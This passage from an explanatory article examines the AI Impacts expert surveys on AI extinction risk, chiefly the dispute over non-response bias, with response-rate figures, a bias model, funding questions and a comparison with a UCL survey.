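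Region made more difference. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America. But the Asian group was more optimistic on the overall-impact question. Its medians were 15% for "extremely good" and 10% for "on balance bad", compared with 10% and 15% in the North American group. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all regions. The Asian group also expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, which may have led its members to expect larger effects, both good and bad.

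Answers to the extinction questions differ between regions at least as much as between the high-thought and low-thought groups, though where people studied is a poor indicator of what they know about alignment. Grace and colleagues compare one characteristic at a time. If people who studied in Asia were also more likely to report a lot of prior thought, some of the apparent effect of prior thought would be a difference between regions.

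## The dispute over who answered

The ESPAI's results come from the 17% of contacted AI researchers who took part in 2022 and the 15% who took part in 2023. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results overstate how worried the field is. Statisticians call this non-response bias.

The objection drew wide attention in January 2024, after news reports put the 5% figure in their headlines. Several researchers explained their doubts in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because many seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell,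 chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and people keen to be heard.

A commenter called lilly raised the statistical objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, under Grace's post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, lilly argued, so they may never have opened the survey, and their answers would have differed from those of the researchers who responded.

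### Response and completion rates

In 2023 the organizers tried to write to every author at the six publication venues. Grace and colleagues report how many people remained at each stage:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
| Working addresses | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

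About 15,200 of the people with working addresses (82%) never opened the survey, so few could have been reacting to its questions, though they may have reacted to the invitation.

The organizers sent an announcement, an invitation and at least four reminders. They also tested payment by offering $50 to 5% of the people on their list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organizers offered everyone $50 for a survey they estimated would take 16 minutes. Payment can reduce bias because it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer.

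Grace and colleagues defend the 15% response rate by citing a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Some surveys do far worse, such as IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025), which drew 348 responses from 30,570 researchers, or about 1%. The comparison did not persuade lilly, who pointed out that few large surveys pay participants so well and that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%.

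A response rate that is normal for its kind of survey can still leave a lot of room for bias. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Only 15% of those contacted responded, so the share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 9% to 94%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the people who did not respond.

Some critics suspected that unconcerned people had started the survey and left when they saw questions about extinction. This can't have mattered much in 2023, when 95% of respondents finished. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the least concerned 5% had left early and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction questions.

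This reply is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. That year 559 of the 738 respondents answered the overall-impact question, and 48% of them gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance. If none of the other 179 would have, the share among all respondents would fall to 36%. People abandon questionnaires for many reasons, so the real effect of dropout was probably much smaller.

The 95% also leaves out the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. They could see only three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have given the worst outcome less than a 5% chance, counting them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to about 49%, just enough to bring the median below 5%. It is very unlikely that all 492 held that view, but the median is sensitive to who answered.

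Critics also complained that only about 150 people answered each extinction question in 2022. The organizers chose them at random, so the small sample makes the estimates less precise but does not bias them. For a group of that size, the margin of error on a share near one half is about eight percentage points. The much larger groups in 2023 gave the same medians.

### How much bias it would take

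In the forum discussion of AI Impacts' results, another commenter asked how large the bias would have to be. If researchers who see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were three times as likely to answer as the rest, a reported share of 40% would correspond to a true share of about 20%. The commenter considered a threefold difference implausibly large.

In general, suppose that a share *s* of respondents holds some view, and that people who hold it answer *k* times as often as people who don't. Each respondent without the view then stands for *k* times as many researchers as a respondent with it, so the true share is *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)). Nobody knows the value of *k*, so the following figures for the 2023 overall-impact question are only an illustration:

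| *k* | True share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | True share giving it at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (worried people answer less) | 48% | 67% |
| 1 (no bias) | 38% | 58% |
| 1.4 | 30% | just under 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 31% |

The median would drop below 5% if the more worried researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the others (*k* ≈ 1.4). With an overall response rate of 15%, that means about 17% of the more worried researchers answered and about 13% of the others, a difference that could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the share who gave an estimate of at least 10% from 38% to 17% would require response rates of about 34% and 11%, and nothing in the invitation seems likely to have caused a gap that large.

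At least 64% of respondents gave the worst outcome some probability above zero. For the true median to be 0%, meaning that the typical researcher sees no danger, these people would have to have been at least 1.8 times as likely to respond as the rest. Response bias could easily have shifted the median from its true value to 5%, but the bias would have to be fairly strong to undermine the broader finding that many researchers see a real chance of catastrophe.

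### Respondents and non-respondents

The organizers repeated their 2016 check of public records, this time with random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person contacted, and people from Asia were 84% as likely.

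Mitchell was therefore right that the survey attracted fewer senior people. But uneven response rates distort the result only if the groups hold different views. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median probability for the worst outcome, and highly cited authors were about as likely as others to give it at least 5%. People who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates on the extinction questions, so having too few of them would lower the survey's estimates.

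Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of respondents. Even if no woman had given the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, correcting for women's lower response rate would only reduce the share of respondents who did from 57.8% to about 55%.

These comparisons also give some idea of how large *k* might be. Ordinary characteristics such as employer and gender changed the chance of answering by a factor of up to about 1.6, so a *k* of 1.4 would not be unusual. However, a researcher's opinion about extinction should affect the chance of answering only if something brings extinction to mind, whereas a well-paid engineer may ignore an offer of $50 whatever the survey is about.

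### What people knew when they decided

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It included some of the organizers' names and affiliations, along with links to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have found out more. Grace replies that the linked pages don't feature extinction prominently. In 2022 she also sent invitations with different logos, including the logo of Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Response rates were similar across these invitations, at 8–9% before most of the reminders, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

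Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. Some wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and nearly all safety researchers would presumably give that answer. Even if all of these respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the others would have done so too, so the median without them would still be at least 5%.

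Other people, like Dietterich, don't take part because they dislike this kind of research. In the 2024 round, the organizers included a link where people could explain why they were not participating, and twelve out of tens of thousands did. Part of the reason for two of them was to prevent effects they expected from such surveys, such as calls to slow AI down or more attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

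Grace writes that such people might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts it, and that even this would have a small effect. If they all gave the worst outcome less than a 5% chance, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 57.8% would fall to about 53%. If they made up one in six non-respondents, as in the poll, it would fall to just under 50%. The poll's twelve answers are too few to show which figure is more accurate.

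Grace's strongest reply is about the respondents who had thought little about the topic, whose median on the extinction questions was also 5%. She argues that they are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because of the topic. Most of them probably hadn't heard of the survey or its organizers either. This is good evidence that committed safety researchers did not produce the 5% median.

The answers from respondents who had thought little about the subject are weaker evidence against a bias toward people who felt uneasy about it. In October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, an email about the future of AI may have appealed more to a researcher with vague misgivings than to one who saw AI as an ordinary tool, and both could truthfully report very little prior thought. Most researchers who had thought little about the subject presumably ignored the invitation too, so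 this group could have the same bias as the full sample.

Grace suggests in the FAQ that the bias could be measured by paying some people much more than $50. If the higher payment persuaded more people to answer and the average estimate fell, that would suggest that reluctant researchers are less worried. In a similar proposal, lilly suggested paying $100 each to a smaller sample, but Grace replied that she had already tried $100 and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. The 2023 payment test could serve as a small version of this check, but Grace and colleagues report its effect on how many people answered, not on what they answered.

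### Funders and the choice of questions

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources to do the most good, and some of its backers have funded campaigns about extinction risk from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies these campaigns, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk, which they say comes at the expense of other issues.

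Grace told the magazine that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think. In the FAQ, she says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders. Much of the money also went to respondents, and she finds it implausible that the organizers would spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce some.

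This is a reasonable answer to the charge that funders influenced the result. However, people who already take extinction seriously may choose different questions from people who don't, whoever pays them. Dietterich objected that respondents had to assume in some questions that HLMI will be built. This is true of the overall-impact question but not of the extinction questions, which had higher average estimates. Also, half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other more familiar harms before seeing any mention of extinction.

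The organizers also chose whom to invite. Mitchell noted that they had left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI, whose authors might well be less concerned about extinction than about present harms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that expert surveys instead over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. A higher response rate would not correct either problem.

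### The University College London survey

Another large survey seems at first to contradict the ESPAI. A team at University College London carried it out in the summer of 2024, according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 4,000 AI researchers took part, which they believe is a record. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. A larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future AI.

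The two results are compatible, because an open-ended question about people's greatest worry does not measure how likely they think any outcome is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

The London survey is also a poor check on non-response bias in the ESPAI, because its own response rate was only 4%. Grace, who runs the ESPAI, adds that the London team reported no efforts to reduce or measure this bias, did not make clear how it chose its population, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys.

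### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the ESPAI again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results as of December 2026, so the 2023 round remains the latest with published risk estimates. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that it should be out soon. She repeated this in the FAQ in October 2025, and the FAQ was still the newest post on AI Impacts' blog in January 2026.
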